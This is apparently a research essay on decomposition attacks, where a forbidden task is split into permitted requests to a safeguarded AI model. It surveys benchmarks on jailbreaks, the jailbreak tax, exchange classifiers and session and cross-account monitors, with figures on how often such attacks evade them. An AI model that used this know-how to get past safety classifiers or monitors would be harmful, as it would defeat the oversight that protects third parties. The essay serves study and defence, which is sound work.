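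The parallel with CFI fails when the user is the attacker. In ordinary software, the program determines the permitted paths and the attacker only supplies input, but in CaMeL the user's request takes the place of the program. If a user asks an agent to carry out a series of permitted steps towards a forbidden result, the plan will contain those steps and the interpreter will follow it exactly. The tags will correctly show that the instructions came from the user. An agent with all four of Qu and colleagues' properties would carry out such a plan more reliably. A safety filter that checks individual steps would not block any of them, because each is permitted by assumption.

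A chatbot may take no action that a defence could check. The pupil with the AI tutor receives only text and puts the essay together afterwards. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not address harm that comes from text, and that CaMeL's designers never intended it to address such harm.

A provider or employer can recover part of the protection by writing the policies itself. The office could forbid its agent to send private calendar entries to anyone not on the entries' list of readers, even if the user asked it to. This works when the owner can specify in advance where particular information must not go. When someone assembles a forbidden result from general knowledge, the parts have no labels restricting where they can go. The provider could instead ban certain combinations of tools, but this would also stop honest people who need those combinations, and a determined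 user could use the tools in separate tasks.

The argument for restricting combinations is therefore strongest when an outsider tries to redirect someone else's agent, which is also the situation that most resembles return-to-libc.

### Removing the parts

Unlike any of these designs, removing dangerous knowledge from the model works no matter who the user is or where the answers are combined. It is analogous to removing functions from libc, which did little good because, as Shacham showed, attackers could build what they needed from the remaining code.

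The Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of this with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, traces the decision to the company's announcement on its Kimi blog on 24 October 2026, which describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run a copy, by 4 November. A provider can't filter or monitor copies that run on other people's computers, so leaving an ability out of the model is one of the few safeguards that remain.

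Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it had gained over Kimi K3. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from better general programming skill, since finding and exploiting a software flaw draws on the same abilities as writing software. If so, Shacham's point applies in a new form, because a capable model can work out some of what its training left out.

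The reduction still matters for long tasks. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attacker had to complete five tasks of this difficulty in a row without retrying, the chance of success would fall from about 61% to 35%. The drop would be much smaller for an attacker who could retry failed tasks.

One test of hacking can't show how well removal would work for other subjects. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot may not have changed what the model learned in its initial training. Leaving the material out of that training could have a larger effect. Removal could also have a larger effect in subjects that depend on particular facts, because a model can't deduce measurements that have to be made in a laboratory.

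Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from legitimate users, much as removing a function from libc would affect every program that uses it. Many people share one model, and some of them need the same knowledge as an attacker to test their own systems for weaknesses. A user who already has the missing material can also supply it by pasting it into a conversation or, with a downloaded model, by training it back in.

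## Does the forbidden result survive being split into parts?

Most of these defences would be unnecessary if forbidden results assembled from permitted answers never worked. People who think return-to-libc is a good analogy for AI assume the assembled result is about as useful as the refused answer, while those who think an AI model is too unlike a program expect errors and poorly fitting parts to spoil it. Researchers have been measuring this since 2024, and the results depend heavily on what they compare.

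### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a model's help than without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that AI evaluators mostly use "uplift" to mean a change in human performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that participants without the model should still have search engines and other ordinary tools, since an attacker would have them too. It also recommends testing the model alone, because otherwise a study can't distinguish people who worked with the model from people who merely passed on its answer.

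Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it. If 2% of people succeed alone and 6% succeed with the model, the difference is 4 percentage points, but the ratio is 3. The ratio makes small changes in rare but serious harms easier to notice. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. Most experiments on splitting tasks report plain success rates, so the difference is easier to use here.

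A fair test of splitting also needs tasks that the weak model fails on its own, the safeguarded strong model refuses, and an unrestricted strong model can do. Suppose the pupil with the AI tutor uses a weaker, unrestricted chatbot to put the pieces together. If the chatbot can write the essay by itself, we learn nothing about the tutor from a good essay. If the tutor will write the essay when asked, the pupil has no reason to split the request. If the tutor couldn't write it even without its rules, we learn nothing about splitting from a bad essay.

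### Two safe models together

Jones and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that developers should not test models only one at a time. They paired leading models with weaker ones that had few safeguards. In one experiment, they asked for code containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model they tested, never produced it, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B tried but succeeded only 2% of the time. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time.

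The gain came from combining two models, since splitting the task usually helped little when one model handled every part. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded 24% of the time when asked directly, 17% when it handled every part itself, and 50% when Claude 3 Opus handled the difficult part. Jones and colleagues concluded that developers should keep testing a model while it is in use, because each new model that anyone releases creates new combinations.

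The figures have some weaknesses. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and Mistral could already do a quarter of the tasks. Later researchers noted that newer leading models didn't refuse the paper's example tasks. If a strong model would have answered a task directly, the experiment can't show that splitting the task recovers something the model withholds.

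### The 2025 benchmark of covert misuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, designed a test to meet all three conditions. They found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a widely used set on hazardous subjects, which Glukhov and colleagues had also used in 2024. So they had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the set into about 4,800 candidate questions that a safeguarded model would be more likely to refuse.

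The team then applied a filter for each condition. The first kept questions on which three strong models that would answer them agreed, which left 4,042. The second kept those that both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused, which left 1,227. The last kept those that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. The team made a smaller effort to produce cybersecurity questions the same way.

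The benchmark treats an answer as correct if the three models agree on it, so it also counts any mistake they all share as correct. The questions do seem to be hard because of the biology they involve. Across ten models, scores on them closely followed general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the older set.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without safeguards, then tried to answer the 50 questions by consulting a strong model that still had its safeguards. For comparison, the team tried four jailbreaks under the same limit on calls to the strong model. The last column shows the results for an improved version of the splitting method.

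| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

The score with GPT-5 rose from 1% to 51%, but the uplift was closer to 25 points than 50 by Brown and colleagues' definition, which subtracts the weak model's score. The attacker would otherwise have relied on the small model, which did about as well as guessing, or 25% if each question has four options. GPT-5's 1% is the wrong baseline because it came from refusals, which score worse than guesses.

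Some rows of the table are weak tests of splitting, because the filtering required only the two Claude models to refuse the questions. o3-mini answered most of them when asked directly, so an attacker could gain little by splitting them. The rows for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the most informative, because both models refused nearly every question.

Even these two models didn't answer all the smaller questions. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. The benchmark therefore measures what the small model can do with about half the answers, rather than what it could do if every request passed the filter. A defender could take some comfort from the refusals, but the remaining answers were enough to double the small model's score.

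The three models that defined the correct answers would score 100% by construction. With GPT-5's help, the small model got about a third of the way from guessing to that score. Part of the remaining gap comes from refused parts and part from mistakes in planning or joining, but the results don't show how much comes from each. The team also had no unrestricted GPT-5 to compare with. Still, a partial result clearly survived, even though the planner couldn't answer the original questions.

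However, splitting produced lower scores than asking directly on the older questions, which strong models answer willingly. An attacker gains from splitting only if the model would refuse the direct question.

The questions were also multiple-choice, like those in Glukhov and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which makes the attacker's job easier than producing a working procedure.

### What the benchmark found about detection

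Brown and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognise the split requests. The score was the chance that it rated a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

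The team then tried stateful monitoring, keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and having a model judge them as a group. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. The method also assumes the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

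The harmless requests in these tests were parts of other questions on the same hazardous subjects. This made attackers harder to detect than they would be in ordinary traffic, where most requests are about other subjects. But attackers are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.86 could still mean many false alarms for each attacker caught.

### Errors that add up

Answers can be wrong even when the model is willing to give them. Suppose that a result needs six parts, that each part is right with probability 0.9, and that mistakes are independent. The chance that all six are right is

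0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

A model that gets each part right nine times in ten therefore produces a fully correct result only about half the time. With twelve parts, the chance falls to 28%.

Gadgets don't lose accuracy in this way, because each one does the same thing every time it runs. Hardware does make mistakes, but error correction lets people treat ordinary computing as deterministic, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

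Checking can also remove much of the loss for an AI user. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that someone with a perfect checker and unlimited independent retries will eventually finish without errors. In the six-part example, this would take about 6.7 answers on average (6 divided by 0.9), plus the work of checking them.

Real checkers miss errors and sometimes "correct" things that were already right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a part is right after one round of checking:

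p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the chance that the part was right before checking. The checker catches an error with probability c, then repairs it with probability r. It wrongly questions a correct part with probability f, and the resulting change spoils that part with probability b. Checking helps only if it repairs more parts than it spoils.

The following figures are invented, but they show how much the checker's skill matters when p is 0.9.

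| Checker | c | r | f | b | Chance that one part is right | Chance that all six are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 90% | 53% |
| Catches every error, retries once | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | – | 99% | 94% |
| Fairly good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 92% | 61% |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 78% | 23% |

The poor checker would do better to leave the answers alone. A pupil who doesn't know the subject could easily change a correct date because it looks odd.

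How much is lost by splitting a task also depends on the subject. The loss should be smaller in programming than in subjects where mistakes are harder to see, because anyone can run a program and see whether it does what they wanted, even if they couldn't have written it. Checking an essay on a novel requires a reader who knows the novel, and checking some claims about the physical world requires an experiment.

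### Asking more than once

People without a checker can still ask the same question several times and choose the most common answer. Meyerson and colleagues tested this with a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. The shortest solution takes just over a million moves. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and accepted each move once it was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, which were often signs of confusion. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

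If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 99.9%, which would raise the chance of getting all six parts right from 53% to about 99%. The number of votes needed grows slowly as the task gets longer.

The method requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one, and the mistakes to be mostly independent. Towers of Hanoi suits it unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues could put the full strategy and the current position of the disks in every request, and could compare moves exactly. Written explanations are harder to compare, since two may differ in every sentence and both be correct. If a model has learned something false, asking it ten times will probably produce the same falsehood each time, and the agreement will make the falsehood look more reliable.

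The attacker also can't count on later answers to expose an early mistake. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* analyses a model of repeated sampling in which later outputs never reveal an error unless something outside the process checks it. In the number game, one false reply likewise led the guest to a wrong number, even though nine others were truthful.

### What the parts leave out

The six-part calculation assumes that six correct parts make a correct whole, but parts that each answer their own question correctly may still not fit together. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss on harmless maths problems. They divided the work into stages and had a model do each one. In one version, the model at each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and in the other it could also read the original problem.

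The largest drop came from Gemma 3 12B on a set of competition problems. It solved 79.5% in a single call, 55.5% when the work was split into stages that could all read the original problem, and 15.0% when the stages couldn't. In the tests where stages did clearly worse than a single call, letting every stage read the original problem typically recovered 63% of the gap. Adding a similar amount of text without the problem's content recovered none of it.

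This repair is hard to use on a refused task, because the strong model would refuse if it could read the whole problem. Someone who splits a forbidden task therefore has to withhold the information that helped most in these tests. The planner still has that information and can use it to reject an answer that doesn't fit or ask a better question. Bu and colleagues used a fixed sequence of stages without this supervision, so their figures probably overstate the loss for an attacker who adapts. Changing the instruction for a single stage moved the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points for the same model.

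### The loss from disguising a request

An attacker can also disguise the whole request instead of splitting it, and that has a price too. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much correctness a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds. The difficulty is that few people can safely judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. They therefore made models refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as school maths, and used jailbreaks to get the answers back. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

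tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A model that usually answers 90% of questions correctly but only 45% when jailbroken has lost half its accuracy, which is a jailbreak tax of 50%. Nikolić and colleagues counted only replies in which the model didn't refuse, so the tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the jailbreak worked.

Across eight jailbreaks, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Telling the model to ignore its new rule did not reduce accuracy, which shows that learning to refuse hadn't damaged its ability to do maths. The loss was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak succeeded, how large the model was or how hard the problems were.

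Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards by rewording maths problems to appear to be about crime. To control for the strange wording, they wrote matching versions about things like unicorns and magic potions. Jailbreaks lowered accuracy on the crime-themed problems by up to 26%. In one example, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but calculated a difference of 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20.

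A permitted question needs no disguise, so someone who splits a task can ask each part plainly and avoid the jailbreak tax. However, splitting loses context and lets mistakes accumulate. Which loss is larger depends on the model. In Brown and colleagues' benchmark, splitting did much better than the four jailbreaks against GPT-5, but the jailbreak tax seems to be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% on science tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

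### Whether the planner needed the model

The more an attacker has to know to divide a task and join the answers, the more likely it is that they would have succeeded without the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that if attackers can produce the forbidden result alone, they can have any model copy it out, and calling this misuse of the model would be meaningless. The model matters only if the attacker is limited in some way. Jones and colleagues suggest two such cases, one where a program has to do the work without a person and one where the task is beyond what people can do.

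In another, more ordinary case, the planner understands the whole task but can't do one difficult part. A pupil may know what an essay on a French novel should contain without being able to read French. A translation would then help a great deal, even though the pupil did all the planning. Help can also save time, but success rates don't measure this unless the test has a time limit.

Brown and colleagues' small model could plan usefully without knowing the answers. Its results improved after training on how to divide harmless questions, and the team's checks led them to attribute this to better questions for the strong model, not to a general increase in ability. So knowing how to ask is at least partly separate from knowing the subject. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, from September 2026, one small model that could consult safeguarded leading models solved 20 of 35 cybersecurity benchmark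 cases it had failed alone, while two other small models solved only 6 of 71. The researchers concluded that consultation "amplifies, rather than replaces" the planner's own ability.

Chatbots helped human beginners less than one might expect. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three series of practice cybersecurity challenges and let half of them use leading 2025 models. On the easiest series, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI, and the differences were mostly not statistically significant.

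The novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. Half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. These people had strong models to answer their questions but still had to plan the work and apply the answers, and most seem to have got stuck there.

The same team then gave the challenges to Claude Code, running publicly available models from early 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human operator gave simple instructions that required no cybersecurity knowledge and occasionally dealt with a program that had stopped responding.

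The agents received whole challenges, so this did not test splitting, and the systems they attacked were practice targets that nobody was defending. The result still weakens the argument that anyone able to plan the parts must already be an expert. In 2025 the novices had to do the planning themselves and most of them failed, but a few months later a program could do it for them.

Better planners also raise the baseline against which uplift is measured. Brown and colleagues point out that downloadable models have historically trailed the best closed ones by at least six months. As downloadable models improve, they get better at combining a strong model's answers, but they also need its help with fewer tasks. Once a downloadable model can complete a task alone, the strong model provides no uplift on that task, and its refusal no longer keeps the result from anyone who can run the downloadable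 model.

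## Can a defender see the whole?

As long as a strong model adds something that attackers can't get elsewhere, its provider has a reason to stop people from splitting refused tasks. In a return-to-libc attack, the whole chain of addresses is in one program's memory, but the parts of a split task may pass through one conversation, several accounts or several companies. A defender's chances therefore depend on how many of the parts one observer can see. A model that judges each request separately has the least information. Classifiers can read a whole exchange, monitors can follow a session, and a provider can compare sessions across accounts, but broader monitoring also burdens honest users more.

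### The model alone

Kothamasu and colleagues measured how often agents notice that a series of steps leads to harm. They turned their catalogue of neutral actions into DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, chat, file storage and a code repository. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

Another language model split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. Three guard models, which detect unsafe requests, labelled about 97% of the parts benign. A person judged 150 of them and agreed with the guard models on 95% to 99%.

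Seven agents then attempted every task both as a single request and in parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, so an agent could learn about earlier parts only from what those parts had left behind, such as a file. A task counted as completed if the agent made every required change, and as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

| Agent's model | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed |
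|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Splitting removed most of the refusals, and refusals of individual parts were even rarer than the table suggests. If Claude Opus 5's refusals fell at random, declining about 2.6% of the parts would produce its 15% refusal rate. The guard models flagged a similar share of the parts, 3%. The agent's refusals may therefore have been reactions to parts that looked bad by themselves, rather than signs that it had recognised the whole.

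GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies, but refusals account for only 32% and 26% of their failures. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of the runs and attributed the difference to overthinking. A small version of Llama that never refuses completed none of the tasks when given them whole, so the tasks need a capable agent.

Clearing the conversation makes this a severe test, though it matches the case of the pupil who spreads questions to the AI tutor over three evenings. An older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, spreads each task over several turns of a conversation. Three of the same agents refused 7% to 24% of its split tasks, compared with 2% to 6% on DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the parts in DecompBench look more innocent. The agents may also have refused more often on MT-AgentRisk because they could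 see the earlier turns.

### One exchange

Reconstruction attacks got past Anthropic's first pair of classifiers because neither classifier examined both the request and the answer, and the answer could be disguised so that it could be understood only with the request. In the same way, two friends with a private code can send a message about a kettle whose real meaning is hidden from anyone who reads only that message.

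*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a replacement called an exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then rereads it with the answer so far after each new batch of words, and can stop the model partway. Anthropic needed no new training method because its existing input classifier worked well when given both the request and the answer.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Anthropic looked for ways to reduce it. It first tried a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because each one only leads to a second check by the larger classifier.

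The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. If x₁, …, xₙ are those numbers at a given word, the probe calculates

score = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful content gets a high score. This takes almost no extra computation. During training, Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. It also arranged the training so that the probe could rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without a penalty. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores almost equally. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different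 mistakes.

To test each system, Anthropic paid people to look for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. It counted an approach as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (old pair = 100) |
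|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability. No approach got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

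The summary also reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 paper. Anthropic later measured the older design at 0.073%, as the table shows, and from that figure the fall is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more ordinary traffic than the two systems before it.

The vulnerability rates are uncertain because the counts are so small. The 198,000 attempts turned up only one high-risk vulnerability, compared with nearly four expected at the old pair's rate, but that difference could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in about a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That difference is harder to attribute to luck, although the questions, the payments and the guarded models changed between tests.

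Anthropic also measured how much accuracy attackers lose by disguising what they want. When asked plainly, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions with four options. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, it got 49% and 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The jailbreak tax, which is the share of the original accuracy lost, was 34% and 56%. Anthropic considers the gap between the two attacks a bad sign, because attackers may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

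Classifiers of this kind can still fail against a persistent attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions, against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries, so AISI advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic instead of judging each interaction separately.

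A company can repair its classifiers once it knows about a jailbreak. In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Willison (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and still reported no universal jailbreak of Mythos. The models soon returned, and Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Such a repair needs a bad exchange to learn from, and permitted answers combined elsewhere don't provide one.

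### One session

A monitor that follows a session judges each new request together with the earlier ones. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 4,634 tasks split into harmless-looking parts, including agent tasks, questions and image requests. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, though that figure is now only of historical interest.

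Their monitor is a small language model with carefully written instructions that evaluates all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives. It stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers tried to defeat it. Chen and colleagues concluded that guarding against this kind of attack is "surprisingly easy".

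It looks less easy if the monitor must also raise the alarm at the right moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned 582 of the same harmful tasks into full transcripts of an agent at work, alongside 583 harmless ones. They marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the overall goal. An alarm before the window interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything wrong, and one after it comes too late to prevent the harm.

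They also tested prompt injection. The table shows three of their 17 monitor set-ups, all running on Gemma 4. The separation score measures how well a monitor tells harmful transcripts from harmless ones. It uses the same scale as in the covert-misuse benchmark, where guessing scores 0.5. For the middle two columns, each monitor was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Separation, split tasks | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged inside the window | Separation, prompt injection |
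|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |

A monitor that read the whole conversation flagged about 95% of split tasks, compared with 78% for one that read a single message at a time. The single-message monitor's high rate suggests that these tasks are easier to catch than tasks in which every step is permitted. In one transcript, for example, the agent writes a phishing email partway through, and a filter could block that email without seeing the rest of the conversation.

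Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. In a harmful session, an early alarm still prevents the harm, so a provider may not mind. But preparatory steps set off many of these alarms, and honest users take such steps too. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early alarms and found one where the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

The monitors also flagged harm that never happened. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies.

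A 10% limit on false alarms is lenient for a real service. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 94% of attacks while flagging 10% of honest sessions, fewer than one in 100 flagged sessions would be an attack. A stricter limit would lower the share of attacks caught. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the separation scores as a sign that these monitors are ready for real traffic. Their transcripts all came from one model, and the test doesn't measure how well the monitors work against someone trying to evade them.

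### Many accounts

A monitor that checks each session separately misses a task whose parts arrive in different sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares requests across accounts quickly enough to act before the model answers. The 2025 covert-misuse benchmark, which had the same first author, tested stateful monitoring only on one user's history at a time.

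An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, e, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system keeps groups of related past requests, each with an average list, or centre, c₁, c₂ and so on. It puts the new request in the group with the greatest similarity,

e · cⱼ

or starts a new group if nothing is similar enough. There are far fewer groups than past requests, so this is much faster than comparing the new request with everything.

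If a new request looks suspicious enough, or if moderately suspicious ones have built up from several sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and then allows or refuses the new one. At the school, this would be like a teacher noticing that five pupils had each asked the tutor for a different paragraph of the same essay. Few requests need this joint reading, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

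In the test, a weaker model divided practice cybersecurity tasks among GPT-5.2 agents, none of which was given the full task. The weaker model solved none of the tasks alone and about 37% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one context at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. The researchers then hid the attacks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats.

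| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard, set to catch more | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Stateful, set to catch more | 85% | 4.3% |

Comparing accounts helped at both levels of traffic. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large. To catch about 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor also had to refuse a larger share of ordinary conversations, 4.3% in the heavier traffic compared with about 3% in the lighter. In a stream of 27,200 ordinary conversations, a 4.3% rate would interrupt about 1,170 of them to catch attacks spread over 272 harmful conversations. A large provider would probably have far more than 100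 ordinary conversations for each harmful one.

"Caught" also has a weak meaning here, because an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. With the heavier traffic, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught fewer attacks. Stopping an attack at step 25 may prevent the worst of it, but the attacker still has the answers to the earlier requests.

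Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groupings. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found that the monitor sometimes put parts of one attack in neighbouring groups, which delayed reading them together. They also found that it kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to address both problems.

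In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People developing a jailbreak tend to try many similar variants, sometimes from different accounts. This supports AISI's advice to watch traffic as a whole. But Brown and colleagues say the monitor does not solve the problem, since a careful enough attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

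### Requests that nothing links

Comparing accounts works only if the parts of an attack resemble one another more than they resemble other users' requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what a provider can do when they don't.

In the number game, even a host who remembered every guest couldn't tell whether ten of them were cooperating, because the host would hear the same questions in the same order either way. No rule for answering the questions can therefore treat the two cases differently. A provider that can't find out who combines its answers has the same problem, however well it understands each request. Sun and colleagues work out how much worse off this leaves honest users.

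Suppose that for every part of an attack, some honest users want exactly the same thing, and that nothing distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is

1 − B / D

or zero if B is larger than D. Here B is the average number of honest requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Protection and false alarms therefore rise together in a straight line. In the simplest version of their data, there are 91 tasks with 365 parts between them, and one honest user wants each part. The monitor has to block one part of each task, so D is 91, or a quarter of the honest requests. Halving the attacker's success would mean blocking an eighth of them.

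A defender's prospects are better if honest users are recognisable, for example because the same accounts regularly ask for the same things. A monitor can then let familiar accounts through and block unfamiliar ones without turning away many honest users. Sun and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying.

They also tested ten policies on the 91 programming tasks, using 11,393 honest requests for the same functions. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of those requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the policies, every acceptable policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. One of the acceptable policies, a version of Brown and colleagues' grouping method, blocked nothing.

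The two studies are compatible because they used different honest users. Brown and colleagues took their ordinary traffic from general coding and web chat, which probably contained few requests for what the attackers wanted. Sun and colleagues deliberately included honest people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. How well a real monitor works therefore depends on how many such people there are, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data doesn't show that number.

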